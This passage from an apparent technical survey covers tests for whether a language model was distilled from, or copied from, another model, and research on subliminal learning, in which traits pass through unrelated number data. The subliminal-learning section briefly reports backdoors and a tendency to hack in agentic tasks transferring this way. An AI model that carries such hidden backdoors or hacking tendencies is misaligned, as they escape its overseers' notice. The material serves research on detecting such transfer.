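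With 100 artificial images, the two versions of the test identified the right teacher for 87% and 89% of students on CIFAR-10, where there were four candidates, and for 75% and 79% on ImageNet, where there were three. On CIFAR-10, five artificial images gave an accuracy of 82%, compared with 58% for five real training images. With 100 images, the real ones did better, at 95%.

They also tested ten public text-to-image models. Since these models don't classify anything, the researchers gave each model and its candidate teacher an empty prompt and the same random starting noise, then compared the pictures. They identified the right teacher 89% of the time with one picture and 100% of the time with 50. They then tested whether they could tell if one model in a pair had taught the other. Their best accuracy across 30 pairs was 86%, compared with 67% for always answering "no", since two thirds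 of the pairs were unrelated.

The test fails when the teacher had only a weak influence. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the developer can mix two training losses:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first term rewards the correct label and the second rewards agreement with the teacher. When $\lambda$ was below 0.5, the student's outputs were sometimes no closer to the teacher's than to those of an independent model with the student's architecture. Language model developers also mix a teacher's text with other data. The 0.5 figure can't be assumed to apply to their models, because the students in this experiment learned from full probabilities rather than text.

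### Suspects that return only text

Most of these tests can't be run on a closed model that returns only text. The table lists what each test needs. Two of the tests work with text alone and are described below.

| Test | From the suspect | From the teacher | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, main test and o1 characters | Probabilities for supplied text | Text, with traces if the student learned from them | Probabilities from a suitable earlier version |
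| Liu and colleagues | Probabilities for supplied text | Probabilities for supplied text | Probabilities from the original student |
| Chen and Du | Probabilities for supplied text, or the likeliest next token | Reasoning text | Questions from the training data; many shadow models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probability of each token produced | Nothing | The questions to check |
| Shi and colleagues | Weights | Class probabilities, or images | Nothing |
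| Jang and colleagues | Text | Text | Several candidates |
| *Leave It to the Experts* | Text | Text | Two extra models to train |

Chen and Du call one of their measures black-box because it checks only whether the suspect's most likely next token matches the teacher's. It performed as well as log probabilities. But the tester has to give the suspect the teacher's text up to each position and ask for one more token. This requires a service that lets users supply the beginning of a reply, and testing 500 traces of 200 tokens each would take 100,000 requests.

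*Leave It to the Experts* describes a test that does not need this access. The tester collects text from the suspect and from the teacher, trains a separate open-weight mixture-of-experts model to imitate each, and compares how the two imitations distribute tokens among their sub-networks. The paper reports 100% accuracy on every set of tasks. The experiments used only one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and students built from one small model, OLMoE-1B-7B, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag an unrelated commercial model as distilled.

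The method of Jang and colleagues, called SCOUT, applies the idea of a reference to sentence patterns. Like Wadhwa and colleagues, they turn text into sequences of part-of-speech labels. They build an average profile for each candidate and measure how far the suspect's answers are from it. Raw distance has the same weakness as raw probability, since some candidates write in a way that is close to everyone. SCOUT therefore uses the other candidates as the reference:

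$$Z = \frac{\text{suspect's distance} - \text{other candidates' average distance}}{\text{spread of the other candidates' distances}}$$

Suppose the suspect's distance is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.35 from candidate B. If the other candidates average 0.50 from A and 0.38 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases, the scores are −2.0 for A and −0.6 for B. The suspect is therefore unusually close to A, even though its distance from B is smaller.

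SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve of the further-trained models, in both mathematics and conversation. On the newly trained students, it detected 18 of 19 for mathematics and 15 of 19 for conversation, with no false detections when the true teacher was missing. These results are better than those of the probability test, which had far more access, but so far they come only from the team that designed SCOUT.

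The test's accuracy depends on the list of candidate teachers. It fell sharply when Jang and colleagues added close relatives of the true teacher, since two releases from one company can use nearly the same sentence patterns. They also found that later fine-tuning on another model's text can make the original teacher impossible to recover with the methods they tried. A developer could do this deliberately, or unintentionally by switching to a newer teacher.

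## Telling a modified copy from a separately trained model

If a model's weights are public, a developer who wants its abilities can download and fine-tune them instead of training a separate model on its text. The developer can then release the result, called a derivative model, under a new name. Many licences restrict this or attach conditions, so the owner of the original may want to show from outputs that a supposedly new model is a modified copy.

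Two models trained separately on the same texts differ in many small ways because their starting weights are random and their training data is shuffled. One might wrongly date an obscure treaty to 1821 and the other to 1840. A modified copy starts from the original's finished weights, so it inherits its quirks. A student learns from its teacher only through the text the teacher generates. If that text doesn't give the treaty's date, the student will usually keep whatever its own base model had learned.

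Copying and distillation therefore call for different tests. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as separate threats. Its test for distillation assumes that the owner can write queries about the task the student learned, where the teacher's behaviour should show. To detect a copy, a tester does better with questions whose answers later training is unlikely to have changed. The likelihood test of Rawat and colleagues subtracts the loss of the suspect's earlier version, which removes the signs of inheritance that a test for copied weights looks for.

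Fine-tuning can change a copy's output space, and it also changes the copy's wording. Modarres and colleagues added an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, to several models and increased its influence in steps. For a Llama model, a classifier became steadily better at telling the adapted version from the original, although it could barely tell each step from the one before. A test for copying therefore needs to measure a property that changes more slowly than style.

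### Agreement on the first token

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the beginning of a sentence, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and check whether both continue with the same token. They avoid beginnings like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete the same way.

No fixed level of agreement proves copying, because any two models that write good English will often choose the same word. The tester therefore needs control models that resemble the source in purpose and ability but from which the suspect was not derived. The tester then checks whether the suspect agrees with the source more often than with any control.

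Suppose the tester sends 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees with the source on 620 of them and with one control on 540. A z-test expresses the difference in standard errors:

$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_c}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}} = \frac{0.62 - 0.54}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.58 \times 0.42/1000}} \approx 3.6$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu_c$ are the two rates of agreement, $\bar\mu$ is their average and $T$ is the number of prompts. If the suspect were equally likely to agree with either model, a difference this large in the source's favour would arise about 0.015% of the time. With the same percentages on only 100 prompts, $z$ would be about 1.1, which is too small to rule out chance.

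The tester repeats this for every control, and the source has to beat all of them. Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method to allow for the number of comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The decision usually depends on the control closest to the suspect.

They tried the method on two collections from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One had 10 pre-trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 derivatives. The other had 57 smaller pre-trained models and 383 derivatives. For each suspect, the test identified either one of the pre-trained models as the parent or none of them. Precision is the share of these identifications that were right, and recall is the share of derivatives whose parent the test found.

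| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was between 90% and 95% and recall between 80% and 90%. Using more prompts identifies more derivatives but also produces more false identifications, because even slight resemblances then become significant. The labels are also imperfect, because the researchers inferred the parents of some of the smaller models from their names, descriptions or the similarity of their weights.

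A tester can use fewer prompts by choosing ones on which the known models tend to disagree. When Nikolić and colleagues did this, agreement between one very similar pair of models fell from 64% to 16%, and they could reach about the same accuracy with 500 prompts as with 3,000 ordinary ones.

The choice of controls matters more. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and to below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialists in medicine and programming. A programming model's outputs will agree more with those of almost any other programming model than with those of a general one, so a tester who uses only general models as controls will mistake a shared speciality for shared weights.

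The format of the prompt can also distort the comparison. *Stemma* reran the first-token test on 770 pairs of models, sending plain text to pre-trained models and using the chat format for most of the others. The AUC was 0.556, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.988 when every model received plain text. This rerun ranked the pairs by raw agreement and left out the controls and the z-test, so it doesn't measure how well the full method works. Anyone testing a commercial chatbot still faces this problem, because the service adds the chat format and an outsider can't remove it.

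### Shared wrong answers

*Stemma* proposes a method that avoids this problem by asking multiple-choice questions and comparing models by the option they choose, however they phrase the reply. With four options per question, each model's choices divide the set of all possible questions into four groups, one for each option, which the paper calls decision regions. Fine-tuning moves some questions from one region to another, but a derivative should keep most of them in the same regions as the source model does.

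Shared correct answers are poor evidence that a suspect model is a copy of the source, since good models tend to agree on them. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia. If both models answer Canberra, the suspect may simply be right. If both answer Sydney, the evidence is still weak, because many weak models make that mistake. Agreement is stronger evidence if the source confidently answers Perth, because few unrelated models will do the same.

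The owner builds a set of such questions using the source's logits:

1. The owner takes 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and asks each one four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter. This shows whether the model is choosing an answer or just a favourite letter.
2. The owner keeps a question only if the source picks the same wrong answer in more than half of the rotations and, on average, gives it at least as much probability as any other option.
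3. The owner drops questions on which an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, gives that wrong answer at least half the time.
4. The owner ranks the remaining questions, favouring those where the source is most confident and Phi agrees least, and keeps the top 40.

The suspect then answers the 40 questions in all four rotations, and its score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the source's wrong answer. This step needs only the suspect's text replies. In one example with Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its instruct version matched 39 of the 40 answers, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched 10, the average expected from random guessing. With 40 randomly chosen questions, they matched 32 and 21.

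Most of the method's accuracy comes from this selection:

| How the owner chooses the 40 questions | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.751 |
| At random from those the source gets wrong | 0.844 |
| At random from those that pass all the filters | 0.948 |
| By rank, from those that pass all the filters | 0.967 |

The 770 pairs came from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. At a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 1% of the unrelated pairs, the method identified 87.8% of the related ones. In a further test, the method had an AUC of 0.995 when the suspect models ran with changes a company might make when deploying a model. These included instructions to act as a teacher or as Stephen Hawking, to reason step by step, or to read retrieved documents first, and some models used different sampling settings.

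These results assume that the provider does not know which questions the owner chose and does not try to recognise or alter the answers, though it may know how the method works. *Stemma* acknowledges that someone could change a model's behaviour on all of MMLU, and suggests using private questions instead. A developer might also weaken the evidence unintentionally by training a derivative to do better on MMLU. The source gets every question in the set wrong, so this training would correct some of the shared mistakes.

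### The order of the training data

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the arbitrary order of the source model's training data, which is much harder to reproduce. A model tends to remember recent examples better than earlier ones, because each new training step partly overwrites what came before. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new. If the suspect model gives higher probability to texts that came later in the source's training, its weights probably came from the source.

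The owner takes a random sample of the source's training texts. For text $i$, let $t_i$ be its position in the training order, $p_S(x_i)$ its probability under the suspect and $p_R(x_i)$ its probability under an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is

$$\phi = \rho\left(\log\frac{p_S(x_i)}{p_R(x_i)},\ t_i\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings of the two quantities. It is 1 if the texts the suspect favours most are exactly the latest ones, and near 0 if there is no connection.

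As in the tests for distillation, the choice of reference model makes a large difference. In one test of Pythia-6.9B-deduped with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference and 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference. With Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on nearly the same data in a different order, it was $8 \times 10^{-20}$. Pythia-6.9B is an almost ideal reference because it assigns high probability to the same texts, but its probabilities don't reflect the order in which the tested model saw them.

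### Why shuffling gives exact p-values

Unlike most p-values, this one doesn't depend on assumptions about how an unrelated model would behave, because the owner shuffled the training data at random. Suppose the source trained on four texts in random order, and the suspect ranks them A, B, C, D from least to most probable. If the suspect has no connection to the source's training run, each of the 24 possible orders was equally likely to be the real one, so the chance that the source trained on them in that same order is 1/24, or about 4.2%.

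The p-value is valid regardless of why the suspect prefers D, even if both models trained on exactly the same texts. D may be a famous speech, or the suspect may have trained on it a hundred times, but neither can have influenced a shuffle done on someone else's computer.

With more texts, the owner can rank the real order among many random reshuffles. The owner then computes the p-value with the formula Chen and Du used for shadow models, but doesn't have to train any models. Chen and Du's test required an innocent suspect to be as likely as any shadow model to take any rank, which was doubtful. The equivalent requirement holds here because the real order is itself a random shuffle. In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues skip the reshuffling and get the p-value from a standard formula for the correlation.

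The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large enough sample clearly distinguishes them from zero. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 is more than six standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about $10^{-10}$.

### Results with probabilities and with text alone

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models, 29 made from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, two families whose developers published the training order. They report p-values of at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, although their detailed tables show seven exceptions. Three are OLMo models with p-values between $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which are still strong evidence. The other four are small Pythia models. The test found little or nothing for three of those, but fine-tuning had also damaged them badly, raising their loss on the original training data from about 3 to between 4.5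 and 5.6. Six models that had trained on neither Pythia order all gave p-values above 0.1.

The trace lasts through much further training. After Pythia-6.9B-deduped had trained for twice as many steps, the data order from the first half of training still gave a p-value of about $10^{-66}$. The test also suggests that the public model Pythia-2.8B-deduped is mislabelled, because the model showed no sign of its documented training order (p = 0.91) but matched the order of the ordinary Pythia models ($p \approx 10^{-60}$).

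This version of the test needs the probabilities the suspect model assigns to supplied text. If the service returns only text, the owner can send the model the first 16 tokens of a training example and check whether it produces the correct next token. One reply per example gives a crude estimate of the probability, but 3 million examples gave a p-value of $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ for OLMo-7B. The service would have to continue raw text rather than answer it as a chat message.

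Sometimes the owner can't query the suspect model and has only text it wrote, such as a series of social media posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this case. The one that needs less computation looks for short sequences of words the text shares with the training data, and checks whether more of them come from late in training. Their estimate that it needs several hundred thousand tokens of text is optimistic. For text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 at 640,000 tokens and 0.025 at 1.28 million. After 10% more training, the median fell below 0.05 only at 19.2 million tokens.

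The other method needs far less text but much more computation. The owner retrains the source model from a late checkpoint several times, shuffling the remaining data differently each time. If the text is more probable under the source than under these copies, it probably came from the source. With two such copies of OLMo-2-7B, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. These p-values are approximate, and fine-tuning weakens the result quickly. In experiments with very small models, the method stopped working once the suspect model had trained on new documents equal to 1% of the original training data, even with 32,000 tokens.

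The main practical obstacle is that usually only the owner knows the order of the training data. Outsiders can run the test for Pythia and OLMo, but most developers keep their data secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check a claim.

### Models trained on the same data

In an appendix, Kuditipudi and colleagues criticise tests that rely on similar outputs. They measured how often several other models produced the same first token as Pythia-1.4B, using prompts from the Pile, the public text dataset used to train Pythia.

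| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Derived from it? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A chat version | Yes | 0.821 |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | No | 0.798 |
| A version fine-tuned on the lamini-docs collection | Yes | 0.771 |
| Phi-2, the closest of ten controls | No | 0.645 |

Pythia-1.4B-deduped was trained separately from Pythia-1.4B, on the same collection with duplicate documents removed. Its outputs agree with Pythia-1.4B's more often than those of one real derivative do, so no fixed agreement threshold could classify these models correctly. With the ten controls that Nikolić and colleagues used for their larger models, the z-test gave a p-value of $9.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and would have misclassified the separately trained model as a derivative.

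The training-order test classifies both of these models correctly. Using the order in which Pythia-1.4B was trained on its data, the test gives a p-value of 0.96 for the separately trained model and $7.4 \times 10^{-9}$ for the lamini-docs derivative.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) later found the same effect with another measure. They gave 32 models 250 prompts and compared the top 20 tokens in one of each model's last layers. The score for two models is the number of tokens their lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Separately trained Pythia models averaged about 0.48, which is the score for two lists that share 13 tokens. Derivatives and their bases averaged 0.39, and models with no known connection averaged 0.22.

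Those derivatives had gone through heavy further training as students of DeepSeek-R1. A more ordinary derivative, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, scored 0.81 against its base. A separately trained model that shares training data with another can therefore look like a heavily modified copy of it, but the results don't suggest that it usually looks like a lightly modified one.

The effect also appears between models from different laboratories. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with models that other organisations had trained on the Pile. After they corrected for tokens that appear whatever the prompt, Cerebras-GPT, which has a different tokenizer, scored 0.35, and RWKV, which isn't a transformer, scored 0.43. Unrelated models scored 0.15.

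Better controls address part of the criticism. None of the ten controls in the Pythia example is known to have been trained on the Pile, so the baseline was too low. Adding GPT-NeoX-20B or another model trained on the Pile would make it fairer. Nikolić and colleagues did something like this in their collection of smaller models, where the controls included both Pythia-410M and Pythia-410M-deduped. Those two models agreed on 62% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of pre-trained models, yet precision across the collection stayed above 90% with up to 2,000 prompts. Nikolić and colleagues don't report how often the test confused those two models.

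But a tester can only add such controls when someone has published the training data and trained several models on it. For a commercial model, nobody outside the company knows which other models saw similar text. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that a control trained on very similar data can raise the baseline so far that it hides a real derivative. Even if controls show that the suspect is closer to the source than to any other model the tester tried, a separate model trained on the source's data might have been just as close.

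*Stemma* includes some difficult comparisons of this kind, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which it treats as unrelated although they come from one developer and had similar training. It has no pair like the two Pythia models, whose shared training data is documented. Unusual errors might distinguish such models better than ordinary word choices, but a mistake that comes from a false statement in the shared data would appear in both.

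### Tests on distilled students

None of the three main papers tests a student that learned from the source's text without taking its weights. Nikolić and colleagues include distilgpt2, a distilled version of GPT-2, among their smaller models, but they list it as a separate pre-trained model and give no result for it as a student.

*Stemma* uses the word "distillation" in a different sense in its results. Six of its seven model families include a distilled model, such as a Qwen2.5-7B trained on R1-style reasoning. The benchmark counts this model as related to Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights it carries, and doesn't compare it with its teacher. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares models by their internal attention patterns, reports similarity of at least 0.987 for "teacher–student pairs", but several of these pairs also consist of a distilled model and its base. Such results show that copied weights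 remain recognisable after distillation from another model, but not that the tests can detect the teacher.

Wu and colleagues found a similar result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model with Alibaba's weights and DeepSeek's reasoning. Their method ranked its true base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first among 33 candidates. For four other R1 students, the base ranked second, behind a close relative. R1, the teacher, wasn't among the candidates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the base would have ranked above it.

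Some of the Pythia derivatives had also learned from another company's model. One had trained on Alpaca, a collection of answers written by an OpenAI model, and the order test still connected it to Pythia with a p-value of $7.8 \times 10^{-24}$. The study did not train a student on text written by Pythia or OLMo, so it doesn't show whether the test would connect such a student to its teacher. The exact p-values can rule out that a suspect model is independent of the source's training run, but a student is not independent of that run, because its teacher's text carries a faint trace of the training order. The tests on text alone needed more than a million tokens to detect this trace directly, so it would probably be very weak in a student, but a low p-value doesn't strictly exclude distillation.

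*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested its method on a real student. The method starts with a multiple-choice question and searches for a string of odd text that, when placed before the question, makes the source model switch to a chosen answer to which it had given a low probability. A suspect model that switches to the same answers on many questions is probably a derivative. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 2,472 answers from Mistral-7B, and ran this test and three older ones before and after that training.

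| Test | Score before distillation | Score after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| TRAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ProFLingo | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The three earlier tests showed no sign of the teacher, as one would expect if they respond only to copied weights. The new test's score rose sharply, so a high score could mean either a copy or a student. But the student had trained on the kind of multiple-choice question the test uses, and the comparison doesn't include a student of a different teacher. Some of the rise may come from practice with such questions rather than from anything specific to Mistral. *Stemma* also uses MMLU questions, and a student trained on the source's answers to them could learn the source's mistakes without any of its weights. An owner who wants to distinguish a copy from a student should therefore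 use private questions that the suspect's developer is unlikely to have put to the source.

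## Traits passed through unrelated text

A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher through text with no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Experiments from October 2026 showed that the effect can occur between models with different base models. It had previously seemed to require a shared base, which would have made it a test of a model's origin.

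### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. The experimenter gives the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
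4. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction. It trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. The experimenter asks the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and counts how often the reply names the teacher's animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes transferred. Nief and colleagues got more animals to transfer in the same Qwen model by changing the training settings. The share of replies naming wolves, for example, rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and 100,000 lists of two-digit numbers. When asked which animal it loved, the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers,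 while students of a teacher with a preference for cats did so in 42%.

Computer code and written reasoning can also carry a preference, and other traits can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of improved letter counting, a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in an agentic task, although the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, a teacher's preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed to students in 7 of 8 models, but the shifts ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10.

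### Why shared weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, its weights move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by $\Delta\theta_T$, and let $J$ be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta_T$, and a small step to reduce that difference changes the student's weights by

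$$\delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The overlap between the two changes is $\Delta\theta_T^{\top}\,\delta\theta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2$, which can't be negative because it is a square.

For example, a model with two weights that outputs only their sum has $J = (1, 1)$. If learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by (0.3, −0.1), the teacher's output rises by 0.2. The student is trained only on that output, so with $\eta = 0.1$, both of its weights rise by 0.02. Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but its weights overall are now closer to the teacher's. If the teacher's weights had changed by (0.3, −0.3) instead, its output would have stayed the same and the student would have learned nothing.

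The theorem covers only one small training step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts, using a small network with 13 outputs. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits with ten of the outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's other three outputs on images of noise. It still recognised 55% of digits on average, against 10% by chance.

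At each step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they removed this overlap from every step, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three spare outputs as well as before. A very small but persistent overlap was therefore enough to pass on the skill. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls shared starting weights a strict prerequisite for this transfer in networks of this kind.

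### The inference about a shared base model

Experiments on language models seemed to support this. When Cloud and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a different base model, the student did not learn the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar one. The vector changes what the model writes about animals and also affects which numbers it chooses. Because models represent concepts differently, those effects on the numbers should do little to teach another model the trait. When the researchers steered an OLMo model with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the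 same traits.

This suggests a test for copied weights. Suppose a company suspects that a rival built its model on the company's weights. The company could give a copy of its own model an odd preference, have it write numbers, and train the rival's model on them. If the rival's model picks up the preference, the two models presumably have the same base. The test would not reveal distillation. For example, the Gemma student of GPT-OSS-120B described earlier should pick up a preference from numbers written by a Gemma teacher, but not from numbers written by GPT-OSS.

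But the theorem shows only that shared weights are sufficient for a small step in the right direction. It doesn't show that they are necessary, so it doesn't support this inference. The evidence that they are necessary came from experiments in which traits failed to transfer between different models, and there were already a few exceptions. Schrodi and colleagues had found modest transfer of preferences between different models through numbers, and two other groups had transferred preferences between model families through ordinary prose.

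### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the inference in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose developers had varied one part of the original training at a time: the random starting weights, the order of the data, or the collection of texts. They trained their own models where the published ones were inadequate. Some Pythia models that supposedly had different starting weights turned out to have the same ones.

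The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, had it write numbers, and trained students on 10,000 filtered lists. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The researchers then measured the probability each student gave to the animal's name as the next word. The table lists the share of students that beat every control and how many percentage points those students were above their matched controls.

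| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
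| Same starting weights, different texts | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same texts | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

"Starting weights" here means a model's random weights before any training. Two models that share them have very different weights by the time the experiment begins, so only the "same model" rows meet the theorem's condition.

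If the preference had no effect, the share of students above every control would rarely exceed about 6% in any row. It exceeded that in every row, so transfer occurred in every condition and none of the shared ingredients is necessary. Transfer was much weaker when the models shared less, though. Among the Pythia students that beat every control, the median gain fell to about a sixth when only the data order changed, and to less than a fortieth when the starting weights changed too. These medians leave out the students that didn't beat every control, which were the majority in every row except the "same model" ones. Shared starting weights didn't help consistently, since they mattered more than data order in Pythia but less than shared texts in OLMo.

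A positive result is still some evidence of a shared base. For Pythia, positive results were about five times as common with the same model as with one that differed in both starting weights and data order. For OLMo, they were only about 2.3 times as common. A very large gain would be more convincing, but even that can mislead, since there was a 61-point gain between two Pythia models that shared only their design and training texts.

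The figures may not apply to commercial models. The models tested are tiny by current standards, and they continue raw text rather than answer users. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training on numbers, which also damaged the student's general language ability. The only pair with different architectures, Pythia and OLMo, has similar tokenizers. But the inference depends on transfer between different models being impossible, or at least very rare, and these results rule that out for small models.

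Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation with the teacher's full probabilities. The students continued ordinary text, and the researchers screened out any mention of the animal. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the different model transferred the preference more effectively than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

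A teacher model with a preference for bears gives "bear" slightly more probability even where the word doesn't appear in the text, which helps explain this transfer. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and left animal names out of the comparison, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, although some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model. The number experiment is closer to the case of a company distilling a rival's model from text alone, because that company never receives the teacher's probabilities.

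A tester can learn even less from a failed transfer than from a successful one. Transfer can be strong in one direction and weak in the other. When trained on the teacher's probabilities, every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters acquired the preference from Pythia-160M, which acquired little from any of them. Some versions of a model saved partway through training were good teachers but poor students. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, even when the same model was both teacher and student.

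### Which tokens carry the trait

At most positions in a list of numbers, a teacher model that prefers cats and one that prefers owls would write the same next token. Suppose that after 145, 267 both would most likely write 389, but that after 389 the first would most likely write 412 and the second 487. The token after 389 is then a divergence token, meaning one where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Schrodi and colleagues found that divergence tokens are rare and that transfer mostly disappears when the student's training skips them. Zur and colleagues had earlier found that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raises that of particular numbers, such as "087", and proposed that these linked numbers pass on the preference. The results of Schrodi and colleagues count against this proposal, because the preference still passed when they left such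 numbers out of the training data.

It is less clear whether the signal lies in the order of the numbers or only in how often each one appears. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its replies, and transfer in GPT-4.1 nano dropped sharply. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the teacher's frequencies. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did. Frequencies might also help explain transfer between different models, if models trained on similar texts associate the same numbers with the same words, but nobody has shown this.

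A second dispute is over whether the effect depends on how the student is trained. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains an adapter that can change each weight matrix in only a few independent directions. The number of directions is the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B first rises and then falls as the rank increases. The preference for wolves appeared in 1.0% of replies at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. They also found none with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for every weight, and concluded that the effect requires an optimiser that adapts the step size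 to each weight.

Tang and colleagues then obtained transfer in Pythia-160M without either of these conditions. They trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate (step size). Transfer therefore doesn't require low-rank adapters, and the earlier failures may have come from an unsuitable learning rate or too little data. But Pythia-160M is very small, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that the effect is fragile in larger models.

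How often a student shows the trait also depends on its system prompt at test time. Nief and colleagues trained the wolf students under Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. At rank 32, the students named a wolf in 50.4% of replies with that prompt and 12.9% without it. On a commercial service, the provider usually adds a system prompt that outsiders can't see.

### Finding the trait in the data or the student

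Reading the training text would not reveal the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a language model examples from number data and asked it to propose the instruction behind them, scoring each attempt over many rounds. In 20 runs, it never named the animal in the instruction. One of its best guesses described a "strict numeric puzzle solver".

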